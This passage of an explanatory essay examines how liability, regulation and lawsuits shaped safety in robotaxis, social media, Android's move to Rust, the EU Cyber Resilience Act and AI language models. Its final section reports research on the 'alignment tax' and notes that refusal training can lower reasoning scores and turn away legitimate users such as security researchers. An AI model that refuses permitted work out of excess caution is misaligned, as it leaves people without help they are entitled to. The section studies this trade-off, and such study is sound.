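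The pedestrian reportedly received a settlement of $8m to $12m, which General Motors could easily afford. Losing the permit stopped Cruise's whole service. A permit can therefore discipline a firm that damages would barely affect, as well as one that can't pay damages but still has a business to lose. But regulators depend on companies for much of their information, which is why Cruise's lack of candour mattered so much. The suspension doesn't fully explain the closure, since General Motors cited the cost of expansion and growing competition.

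### Waymo's safety record

Waymo kept its permits and grew. Bloomberg's estimates of its fleet in 13 metropolitan areas add up to at least 3,600 cars (Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). When Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, tens of thousands of people had already signed up (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It provided 1,528,823 rides in California that month, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In October it added nearly 250 square miles to its service areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

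Waymo publishes its crash record for 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The table gives crashes per million miles.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The Waymo figures come from federally required crash reports and count crashes regardless of fault. The figures for human drivers come from police reports for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate because roughly one in three injury crashes is never reported to the police.

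The company chose the method, but outside researchers have reached a similar conclusion. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read each crash report and counted only the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 68 percent fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. Its crash rate was only 35 percent lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco and was 4 percent higher in Austin, though on few miles. The published abstract, *Rise of the machines*, adds that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 percent less often.

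Streetsblog USA (2026) argued that the human average sets too low a bar because it includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo partly answers this with a study of 25 million miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re. It found that Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims than recent car models, which have better safety equipment than the average car. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Hubbard reports that nearly half of the miles they now drive in California carry no passenger, so there are fewer people to injure. Empty cars cannot explain the similar fall in airbag deployments, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

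Deaths are still too rare to assess separately. At the national rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have only about three in 271 million miles.

Crash rates also don't capture other kinds of failure. Waymo recalled thousands of cars in 2026 and suspended freeway trips after some drove through construction zones at high speed, and its cars repeatedly failed to stop for school buses (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). Others delayed emergency crews, which led a California congressman to propose national procedures (Maxwell, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*, 2026).

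Cruise and Waymo worked under the same rules, so the rules alone cannot explain why Cruise crashed so much more often. The comparison shows that a permit system can stop one company without stopping its more careful competitor, but not that permits made Waymo careful. Arizona requires far less of driverless companies than California does, yet Waymo's injury-crash rate is slightly lower in Phoenix than in San Francisco. The comparison also does not prove that safety caused Waymo's growth, because Alphabet's money and Waymo's longer experience could have produced both.

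Waymo also has a stronger financial reason to be careful than most carmakers, because it owns and operates its cars and has no driver to share the blame. It voluntarily publishes its mileage, which lets passengers see its safety record, but they cannot compare that record with competitors' because no competitor does the same.

### The Autopilot verdict

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay alert. On 25 April 2019 a Florida driver using it bent down to pick up a phone. The car ran through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible and ordered it to pay about $43m in compensation and $200m in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

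In the first section's worked example, a firm that paid a third of the damages kept its old design. Punitive damages reversed that incentive for Tesla. If $43m is a third of the compensation, the full harm was about $130m, and Tesla owes nearly twice that. That multiple would be about right for deterrence if victims could make the company pay in only half of similar cases, but nobody knows the true proportion.

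Tesla appealed the verdict, and in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn it or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argued that excessive awards deter useful innovation, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report. Under that limit, Tesla would still pay about $170m, or 1.3 times the harm. A Florida bill to restrict lawsuits over driver-assistance systems had stalled in March.

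Regulators prompted the main changes to Autopilot. In December 2023, before the verdict and after a long NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers. In December 2025 California's DMV threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars because its marketing of Autopilot had misled buyers. The next month Tesla stopped including Autopilot as standard on new American cars, and it then dropped the name from its marketing in California. The verdict may have added to the pressure, but the timing fits the licence threat better.

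Ratings have had less effect on driver-assistance systems so far. In 2024 IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 such systems, including Tesla's, and gave 11 of them its lowest grade. Unlike a good crash-test score, a good grade would mean more interruptions for the driver, which may make the system harder to sell.

### Federal rules for driverless cars

The United States has no federal standard for how a driverless car must drive. Carmakers certify their own cars against equipment standards that assume a human driver. Waymo met those standards by adding its sensors to ordinary cars with steering wheels and pedals. Cruise designed the Origin, a shuttle with neither, and asked NHTSA for an exemption in 2022. Its owner, General Motors, was still waiting for a decision when it shelved the Origin in 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty. The equipment standards worked like a premarket approval process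 with no deadline for unusual designs such as the Origin.

In July 2026 NHTSA gave the first commercial exemption to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, for up to 2,500 cars a year over two years. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) raises the concern that oversight built around one company will favour it over later entrants. NHTSA also proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for cars that no human will drive. Popa's *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles* (2026) says this would help both Tesla and Zoox. Bode wrote for Techdirt that by September NHTSA was investigating the Cybercabs that Tesla had put on the road in Austin without seeking an exemption.

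Driverless-car companies object to the equipment rules but want national safety rules, partly because these would replace differing state laws. NHTSA plans tests of driving behaviour, which it hopes to complete before President Trump's term ends. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that manufacturers should be able to know "with certainty" whether a car meets the requirements. Porter and van der Linde favour this kind of predictable rule, provided that regulators write the tests broadly enough. Under a narrow crash test, some carmakers strengthened only the driver's side of their cars.

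*Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?* (Carney, 2026) instead calls the injury-law industry the biggest obstacle to safer cars. Waymo's expansion is evidence against this, because the company grew without special protection from lawsuits. Lawsuits may be a bigger obstacle for smaller companies, which cannot absorb a verdict like Tesla's.

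## Social media and apps: legal immunity, design rules and lawsuits

American carmakers have had to defend their designs in court since the 1960s. Social media companies mostly avoided this for almost 30 years, because a 1996 law shields them from liability for what their users post. They also have less reason than carmakers to advertise safety, since their services are free and advertisers pay for users' attention. In 2026 a jury made two of these companies pay for addictive design for the first time, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to limit teenagers' time on both.

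### The 1996 immunity

In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory message because it removed some offensive messages and so acted as a publisher. In 1991 another court had cleared CompuServe, which did not screen messages. An online company could therefore lower its legal risk by ignoring what its users wrote.

Congress reversed this with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of something that another person wrote. A service can also remove offensive material in good faith without becoming liable for the rest. The immunity does not cover federal crimes or copyright. A federal appeals court read the immunity very broadly in 1997, ruling that AOL was not liable to a man whom an anonymous user had defamed, even though he had told the company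 about the posts.

Supporters credit the law with making the industry possible. The legal scholar Jeff Kosseff called his 2019 book about it *The Twenty-Six Words That Created the Internet*. The argument depends more on the cost of defending lawsuits than on the cost of losing them. Suppose one post in ten million leads to a suit that costs $50,000 to defend. A start-up with a million posts a day would face about 36 suits a year and pay about $1.8m to defend them, even if it won every one. It might stop hosting other people's posts, much as DuPont stopped selling polymers to implant makers.

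Critics reply that the law removed the reason to design for safety. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend impersonated him on the dating app Grindr and sent more than 1,000 men to his home and workplace. Herrick argued that the app was defective because it had no effective way to stop such abuse, but the courts dismissed his case under Section 230. Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes (2017) would keep the immunity only for services that take reasonable steps against unlawful uses, a proposal that resembles a compliance defence.

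Both readings can be true. In the first section's worked example, a firm with no liability keeps its old design because the redesign costs money and saves it nothing. Having no liability also makes it easier for the firm to launch a product whose benefits go mostly to its users.

### How investors responded to liability rules

No study has isolated Section 230's effect on investment. The law took effect nationwide when the industry barely existed, so there is no comparison group. The closest evidence comes from copyright.

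In 2008 an appeals court ruled that the cable company Cablevision did not itself infringe copyright by letting customers record programmes on its servers. The economist Josh Lerner (2011) compared venture capital for cloud computing companies in the United States and Europe before and after the ruling. He estimated that the ruling led to an extra $728m to $1.3bn of investment in the American companies over two and a half years. The financial crisis began soon after the ruling and may have affected the two regions differently. Still, the result fits the general finding that firms invest more when legal uncertainty falls.

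A survey by the consultancy Booz & Company in the same year found a larger effect: making websites liable for users' pirated uploads would cut the number of interested angel investors, who fund very young companies, by 81 percent. Google sponsored the survey, and the investors were predicting their own behaviour. Such predictions can be unreliable, as the plastics industry's 1974 forecast of its own closure was.

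Congress created a better test in 2018 by removing the immunity for services that knowingly help sex trafficking. Craigslist, a classified advertising site, closed its personal ads within days, saying it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Most of those advertisers had nothing to do with trafficking. The threat of liability had removed a useful product, yet GAO reported in 2021 that prosecutors had used the law's new criminal offence only once.

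### Why safety may not pay

Meta took $63.06bn of its $64.60bn revenue from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Its apps had 3.64 billion daily users, so advertising brought in about 19 cents per user per day. At that rate, a design change that cut advertising revenue by 1 percent would cost the company roughly $2.5bn a year.

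A platform company loses revenue when it loses users' attention, but other people bear much of the harm its product causes. The target of an abusive post may not use the platform. Parents and schools deal with teenagers who have slept too little. Even users who would prefer to leave may stay because their friends do.

Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) measured this last problem among American students. On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks if everyone else stayed on it, and $47 to give up Instagram. But they would have paid $28 to have everyone at their university, including themselves, leave TikTok, and $10 for Instagram. Heavy use is poor evidence that people are glad the product exists. If one platform makes itself less absorbing, it loses users to its rivals, and those users still don't get what they want, which is for everyone to cut back together.

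### Experiments on feeds, notifications and time limits

Several experiments have tested whether a safer feed costs a platform money. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) persuaded people to install a browser extension that tracked their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks, the extension also hid toxic posts and comments, defined as rude, disrespectful or hostile ones, from a randomly chosen group. The experiment had 742 participants, according to one of the researchers in ProMarket (2025).

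People who saw less toxic content spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. Their own posts were also less toxic. A separate survey experiment suggested that hostile content attracts people partly through curiosity, so users may click on it without being better off. The extension worked only in a web browser, so the result may not carry over to phones.

Kalra (2025) found a larger loss in an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian video app similar to TikTok. Replacing the personalised feed with randomly chosen posts cut exposure to toxic content by 27 percent, but total use fell by 35 percent. Because use fell more than toxic exposure, much of the improvement may have come from people seeing fewer posts. The remaining toxic posts also did more damage, since users shared a larger proportion of those they saw. A random feed removes all the benefits of personalisation,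 so the 35 percent is a poor estimate of how much use would fall if the app removed only toxic posts.

Some researchers have found no such conflict. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a Bluesky study that compared an engagement-based feed with two alternatives, one of them chronological. Both alternatives showed people less contentious content and still gave them a good experience. Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured, because a person can enjoy a feed more but spend less time on it, and platforms earn money from the time people spend.

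Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to test chronological feeds during the 2020 American election. People who got them for three months saw less uncivil content on Facebook but spent much less time on both Facebook and Instagram. Some of the Instagram users spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead.

The best example of a loss that turned into a gain is an experiment with notifications. In a 2022 post, Meta's data analysts described how Facebook sent some people only the few notifications most relevant to them. They visited less at first, but after about a year they were using the app more than people who had received the usual number, and they were more satisfied. A company that judges a change after a month would have rejected it. Meta itself chose to publish the result, and the analysts removed the least useful notifications rather than the most tempting ones.

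Cutting notifications also has mixed effects on users. Nicholas Fitz and colleagues (2019) found that people who received their notifications in three batches a day felt happier and more in control, while people who received none felt more anxious. Other researchers had people switch notifications off for a week and found no drop in the time they spent on their phones.

Time limits have a clearer effect. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) gave about 2,000 American adults an app that let them set their own daily limits. The app reduced their use of social media and similar apps by 16 percent over 12 weeks. They estimated that lack of self-control explained 31 percent of the time people spent on these apps. Limits are thus an improvement many users want, but a platform that sells attention has little reason to offer effective ones.

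In 2023 TikTok gave teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day, which they could pass by entering a code. Using court documents that Kentucky had failed to redact properly, NPR reported in 2024 that the tool had reduced teenagers' average use in tests from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. The documents listed improving public trust through media coverage as a measure of the tool's success.

### The Children's Code

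Britain tried to change designs by regulation. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, published the Children's Code, a set of 15 standards for online services that children are likely to use. Companies had until September 2021 to comply. The standards require high privacy settings by default and tell companies not to use children's data in ways that harm them or to nudge children into weakening their privacy protections. Companies that breach the underlying law can be fined up to 4 percent of their worldwide revenue.

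In a report for a research centre at the London School of Economics, Steve Wood (2024) counted 128 changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and 2024 to protect children. Of these, 42 came in 2021, while the other years averaged about 12. In the weeks before the deadline, Instagram made new accounts private by default for people under 16, YouTube turned off autoplay by default for people under 18, and TikTok stopped sending teenagers notifications late in the evening. The companies applied many of these changes worldwide.

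The timing is good evidence that the Code mattered, though in the same year American politicians were also questioning the companies about children, and Ireland and the European Union were preparing their own rules. The companies rarely named a law as the reason for a change. Wood was Britain's deputy information commissioner when the Code was drafted, so he was partly judging his own work.

Counting announcements also doesn't show whether the changes worked. In 2025 Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer who now campaigns for child safety, and university researchers tested 47 safety features that Instagram had announced for teenagers. They judged only eight fully effective and found that 30 were ineffective or no longer existed. Meta disputed the findings. A platform can satisfy a rule about settings without reducing the harm they are meant to prevent, just as some carmakers complied with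 crash tests only on the driver's side.

Wood counted changes at four of the world's richest companies, which can afford to build a separate version of a product for teenagers. Small services have fewer options. When Britain's broader Online Safety Act began to apply in 2025, the volunteers who ran the Hamster Forum, a pet owners' site, closed it because they could not manage the new duties, and directed members to Instagram.

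### The EU privacy law and the missing apps

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, requires companies to have a legal basis for collecting personal data, to explain what they collect and to delete it on request. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store, a market with many small firms, from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law caused about a third of the available apps to disappear and the number of new apps to fall by half in the following quarters.

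The drop in new apps matters more than the loss of existing ones, since many of the apps that left had few users. Developers cannot predict which apps will succeed, so having fewer new apps also means having fewer popular ones. If one new app in 1,000 becomes popular, halving the number of new apps from 100,000 to 50,000 cuts the number of popular ones from 100 to 50. Janssen and colleagues estimate that in the long run the law reduces both the use of apps and their value to consumers by about a third. They did not put a value on the privacy that consumers gained.

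The size of the effect is uncertain. The law applies to any app that collects data from people in Europe, wherever its developer lives, so there was no clearly unaffected group of apps to compare. Google was also tightening its own rules and removing poor apps during these years.

Other studies, covering shorter periods, found effects in the same direction. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found in 2018 that European technology ventures completed about 18 percent fewer funding deals than American ones after the law took effect. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites cut their outside technology suppliers by 15 percent. Google lost less business than smaller suppliers, so the market became 17 percent more concentrated. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018.

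Compliance costs small and large developers about the same, which explains why large platforms changed their products under the Children's Code while many small apps disappeared under the GDPR. Premarket approval had the same effect on medical device companies with little FDA experience. Large platforms may benefit from a costly rule if it keeps out competitors.

### Lawsuits about design

Lawyers got around Section 230 by suing a platform as a manufacturer. In 2017 three young men in Wisconsin died when their car left the road at more than 100 mph. One of them had been using a Snapchat filter that showed how fast the phone was moving, and many users believed that the app rewarded them for exceeding 100 mph. Their parents sued Snap, Snapchat's owner, for negligent design. In May 2021 a federal appeals court let the case proceed because the claim did not depend on anything a user had posted.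 Snap removed the filter a month later.

The same reasoning can end a product. Omegle, a website that connected strangers at random for video chats, matched an 11-year-old girl with a man who went on to abuse her. In 2022 a judge ruled that she could sue over the matching system. The company settled in November 2023 and closed the site, which her lawyer said was a condition of the settlement. Snap could drop its filter and lose almost nothing, but Omegle offered only random matching, so it resembled a device with no safer alternative.

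Thousands of plaintiffs, including families, school districts and states, sued the large platforms, accusing them of making their apps addictive to children. In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases, ruled that Section 230 barred injury claims over endless feeds and the absence of time limits or night blocks, because those claims concern how a company publishes content. She allowed claims over weak parental controls, poor age checks and failure to warn users to continue.

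### The verdicts of 2026

The first case to reach a verdict was that of a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., who testified that she began using social media at about age six. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, according to MyNewsLA's *Meta to Change FB, IG in Nearly $17B Settlement* (2026). On 25 March a Los Angeles jury awarded her $3m in compensation, 70 percent from Meta and 30 percent from YouTube. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports that the jury added punitive damages of $2.1m against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, after finding that they had failed to warn her of the risks.

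The sum is trivial for either company, but more than 3,000 similar cases await trial in California's state courts, and a similar number in the federal courts. If all the state cases ended like K.G.M.'s, the damages would total about $18bn. Many would probably fail, because it is hard to prove that a particular feature, rather than something else in a teenager's life, caused an illness. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the trial judge upheld the verdict in June. Both companies appealed in July.

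In a different kind of case, brought by New Mexico, a jury decided in March that Meta had broken the state's consumer law thousands of times by hiding what it knew about harm to children, and imposed a $375m penalty (ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026)). On 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid found that Meta's platforms were also a public nuisance, a legal idea usually applied to things like pollution, and ordered Meta to pay $567m into a fund to repair the harm.

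Biedscheid also ordered changes to the apps in New Mexico, including a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a ban on most notifications at night and during school. PPC Land explains that he chose measures that do not change how content is ranked. Meta has no deadline to introduce them and said it would appeal, according to Education Week (2026). The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, praised the judgment but complained in KANW (2026) that decades-old laws still limited what his office could do. A summary in the Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) mentions a newer New Mexico ruling of $25bn. That figure is hard to reconcile with Meta's results for the same quarter, for which Xinhua reports only one legal charge, $9.89bn for a settlement with other states.

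### The settlement with the states

That settlement ended a federal trial on 26 August, eight days after it began. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories up to $17.1bn, and Texas more than $1bn in a separate agreement. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Judge Gonzalez Rogers later approved the main deal after questioning the lawyers about its details at a hearing, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

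Under a settlement with Meta, users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, and a block from midnight to 6am. Only a parent can lift either restriction, and neither applies to direct messages. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office, also lists hidden like counts, muted notifications at night and during school, a ban on cosmetic surgery filters and the option of a feed without personalised recommendations. Meta must also build a system to estimate users' ages and let an independent auditor check its compliance.

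The payments do little to change Meta's incentives. According to Meta (2026), about $12.7bn is guaranteed over ten years, or roughly $1.3bn a year, which is half of what it would lose from a 1 percent fall in advertising revenue. The amount stays the same whether its apps become safer or more harmful. A law scholar writing in Fortune (2026) calls the deal a tax of about 1 percent. The product changes matter more because a court can enforce them. They also include time limits and night blocks, which Gonzalez Rogers had ruled that injured users could not demand.

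Lawmakers had also struggled to impose such limits. A federal judge blocked California's version of the Children's Code in 2023 on free-speech grounds. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan) describes the settlement as achieving what lawmakers had sought but could not require. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) notes that some observers object to the settlement because the states won concessions that might not have survived constitutional review if a court or legislature had ordered them.

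Meta will pay the remaining $5.3bn only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and each pay a matching sum. If they do, Meta must also cut its daily limit to one hour and extend the night block to 10pm–7am. Meta justifies the condition by saying that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. The chronological-feed experiment supports this claim, and so does the finding that students would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok. Platformer, however, calls the condition a game of prisoner's dilemma in which Meta is posing as a moral leader.

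An example shows why Meta might willingly pay more for its rivals to join. Suppose two apps each earn $10bn from teenagers. If only one introduces a night block, it loses $3bn, of which $2bn goes to the other. If both do, each loses $1bn. Neither would act alone, but an app already forced to act gains $2bn when its rival follows. The states get an ally in pressing the rest of the industry.

The deal leaves in place some of the features critics consider most harmful. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, quote Stanford researcher Jennifer King, who objects that infinite scroll remains. Others told them that the deal relies too much on parents and that the public will probably not see the auditor's reports. An expert interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) expects determined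 teenagers to find ways around the limits. Florida refused to sign because it thought the terms were too weak.

### Settling before trial

Most of the companies have avoided juries since the K.G.M. verdict. In May, Google, Meta, TikTok and Snap settled the first federal case brought by a school district, and the next is due in January 2027, according to *Tech Oversight Project Statement on Big Tech’s MDL Settlement* (2026), from a group that campaigns against large technology companies. TikTok agreed in September to pay Alabama at least $100m. In early November, Snap settled with two teenagers on the morning that opening statements were due in Los Angeles, after the three other companies had already settled.

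Judges chose these cases as bellwethers, test cases that show both sides what the remaining cases are worth. In *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, Bansal (2026) quotes the law professor Eric Goldman's complaint that settling a test case leaves unresolved all the questions the trial was meant to answer. Confidential terms also hide which features the companies thought they could not defend, so the settlements give no guidance to an engineer deciding whether to keep autoplay. A published verdict, even one under appeal, at least identifies the conduct that a jury objected to.

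One advantage of settling over long litigation is that a company can then change its product without fearing that the redesign will be used as evidence against it. Medical device firms launched fewer products during mass lawsuits, partly because of this risk.

### What prompted each change

The table sorts the main product changes by their most likely cause.

| Change | Date | Likely cause | Evidence |
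|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist closes personal ads | March 2018 | Loss of immunity | The company gave this reason |
| Snapchat removes speed filter | June 2021 | Lawsuit | A month after the appeals ruling |
| Private accounts on Instagram and no autoplay on YouTube for teenagers | July–August 2021 | Regulation | Weeks before the Children's Code deadline |
| Instagram pauses work on a version for children | September 2021 | Publicity | Two weeks after the press published leaked internal research |
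| Omegle closes | November 2023 | Lawsuit | Condition of the settlement |
| Instagram introduces Teen Accounts with stricter defaults | September 2024 | Unclear | States had sued, while Congress and Britain were preparing rules |
| Time limits and night blocks on Facebook and Instagram | Agreed August 2026 | Lawsuit | Court-approved agreement |

The causes influenced one another. Lawsuits produced many of the internal documents that journalists later reported on, and the leaked research of 2021 led dozens of states to investigate Meta and then sue it. Regulation led to the most changes, but most were default settings that cost the companies little. The limits that threaten revenue came only after a jury verdict and a trial that could have led to much larger penalties.

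Researchers may soon be able to measure whether those limits make the apps better for teenagers. Meta has agreed to share data from consenting users with an independent research foundation. The settlement's protections apply only in the participating states, so teenagers in Florida will form a natural comparison group unless Meta voluntarily extends the protections. Researchers could then see whether time limits improve sleep and mood, and whether teenagers who lose an hour on Instagram spend it on TikTok.

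## Software and AI models: what security and safety work does to quality

Meta agreed to strict time limits for teenagers only after a trial had begun. Google switched much of its Android phone software to a different programming language without a court or regulator requiring it, and found that its engineers then wasted less work.

### Rust in Android

Much of Android is written in C and C++, languages that leave programmers to manage memory themselves. Mistakes in managing it cause memory-safety bugs. If a program reserves space for 16 characters and copies in 20, the last four overwrite whatever data sits next to that space. An attacker who chooses those four characters can sometimes take control of the program. A program may also keep using memory it has released, which may already hold other data. According to the Android Open Source Project, memory-safety bugs have been the top source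 of Android's security flaws since its first release.

Rust, a newer language, prevents most of them. Its compiler, which turns written code into something a phone can run, tracks which part of a program owns each piece of data and rejects code that could use the data after its release. A Rust program also stops if it tries to reach past the end of a list, which annoys the user but gives an attacker no control. Programmers can bypass some of these checks in blocks marked "unsafe", which make up about 4 percent of Android's Rust code.

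Vander Stoep (2025) reports in Google's *Rust in Android* that memory-safety bugs fell below 20 percent of Android's security flaws in 2025, compared with an industry norm of 70 percent. Their number had already dropped from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). Google concentrated on writing new code in Rust rather than converting all its existing code.

Rust's effect on development speed surprised Google. Its engineers had to undo medium-sized and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. Rust changes also spent about 25 percent less time in code review, where colleagues check a change before accepting it, and needed about 20 percent fewer revisions. Undoing a change can hold up other teams and lead to an inquiry into what went wrong. But Google published only the ratio of undone changes, not the underlying rates, so the benefit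 could be large if it used to undo four large changes in 100 or slight if it used to undo four in 10,000.

Google also estimates that its Rust code has over 1,000 times fewer memory-safety bugs per line than its C and C++ code. It had found one such bug in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million, shortly before the code would have shipped. The historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. The ratio will probably shrink, because the Rust code is young and the C and C++ code has been searched for many years. But if ten more bugs turned up in the same Rust code, its rate would still be about 450 times lower.

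All these figures come from Google, which made the decision to use Rust, and they may partly reflect which code it chose to write in Rust. In any language, a self-contained new component is easier to get right than a change to a tangled old one. Google compared changes of similar size, and many of the developers work in both languages, but this does not account for differences in the code they were changing. The fall in memory-safety bugs is easier to attribute to Rust, because its compiler blocks that kind of mistake.

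Android is therefore good evidence that a safer product can also be cheaper to build. It is poor evidence that legal pressure is needed, because software makers seldom pay damages for security flaws and Google adopted Rust anyway. The productivity gain resembles the savings from lighting projects that companies overlooked until the Environmental Protection Agency pointed them out. Google chose Rust for security and discovered the gain afterwards, so a company that cared less about security might never have found it.

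### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require secure design from 11 December 2027, when its main duties start. The Act entered into force in December 2024, but only its reporting duties apply so far. They began on 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's government page *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The Act covers "products with digital elements", which McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* describes as hardware and software that connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or network.

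A manufacturer must now report flaws in its product that attackers are using, and severe security incidents affecting the product, once it learns of them. Routine bugs, and flaws the manufacturer fixes before anyone exploits them, do not have to be reported, according to TechTarget. The report goes through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*). itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives the deadlines as 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for the main notification. A final report on a flaw is due 14 days after a fix is available.

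Most of the Act will apply to goods sold before December 2027 only if their makers substantially modify them. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, however, the reporting duty applies regardless of when a product went on sale and continues after the maker stops supporting it. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes the European Commission's more than 80 pages of non-binding guidance on these rules.

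Companies used to share such information voluntarily, and Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026) expects the legal duty to put more pressure on them to fix what they report. But the duty covers only flaws a manufacturer knows about, and manufacturers do not have to search their old products for flaws. A firm that avoids looking has less to report, much as an online service in the early 1990s could lower its legal risk by not reading its users' messages. The design and maintenance duties of 2027 should narrow that gap. They let firms choose how to make a product secure, as Porter and van der Linde favour, but they could also burden small developers heavily, as the GDPR did. Three months of reporting is too short a record to test either possibility.

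### Training on human feedback

Developers of AI language models face a similar question about whether safety work makes the product better or worse. A model first learns to predict the next word in huge collections of text. The developer then asks people to compare pairs of the model's answers, trains a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher. Developers use this method, called training on human feedback, both to make models helpful and to make them decline dangerous requests.

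Early results were encouraging. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a small model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which lacked this training but had more than 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). The training also made answers more truthful. It lowered scores on some reading and translation tests, but mixing in more of the original text-prediction training recovered most of the loss. In the same year Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that the training lowered small models' scores on standard tests, while models with 13 billion parameters or more did as well as before or better.

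Researchers call such losses an alignment tax, a term that *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces to work by Amanda Askell and colleagues in 2021. The tax would matter little for the much larger models that companies sell today if it shrank as models grew. But a 2025 review, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, describes later work by Lin and colleagues in which training with human feedback again reduced performance on translation, reading comprehension and question answering.

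People disagree partly because the word "safety" covers two kinds of change. A model that answers truthfully and does what the user asked is both safer and more useful, and customers will pay for it. A model that refuses to help write a computer virus mostly protects people outside the sale, as good brakes protect pedestrians. The refusal makes the product worse for the user who wanted the virus, and also for a security researcher who had a good reason to ask. The gains of 2022 came largely from following instructions, while most of the measured losses since then involve refusals.

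### The cost to reasoning

Since late 2024, developers have sold reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) further trained a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. One set of responses gave each question a short, fixed thought and a refusal, and the other gave a long chain of reasoning. They then tested the model on mathematics, graduate-level science and 1,000 new harmful questions.

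| Version of the model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on long, reasoned responses | 56.3% | 30.8% |

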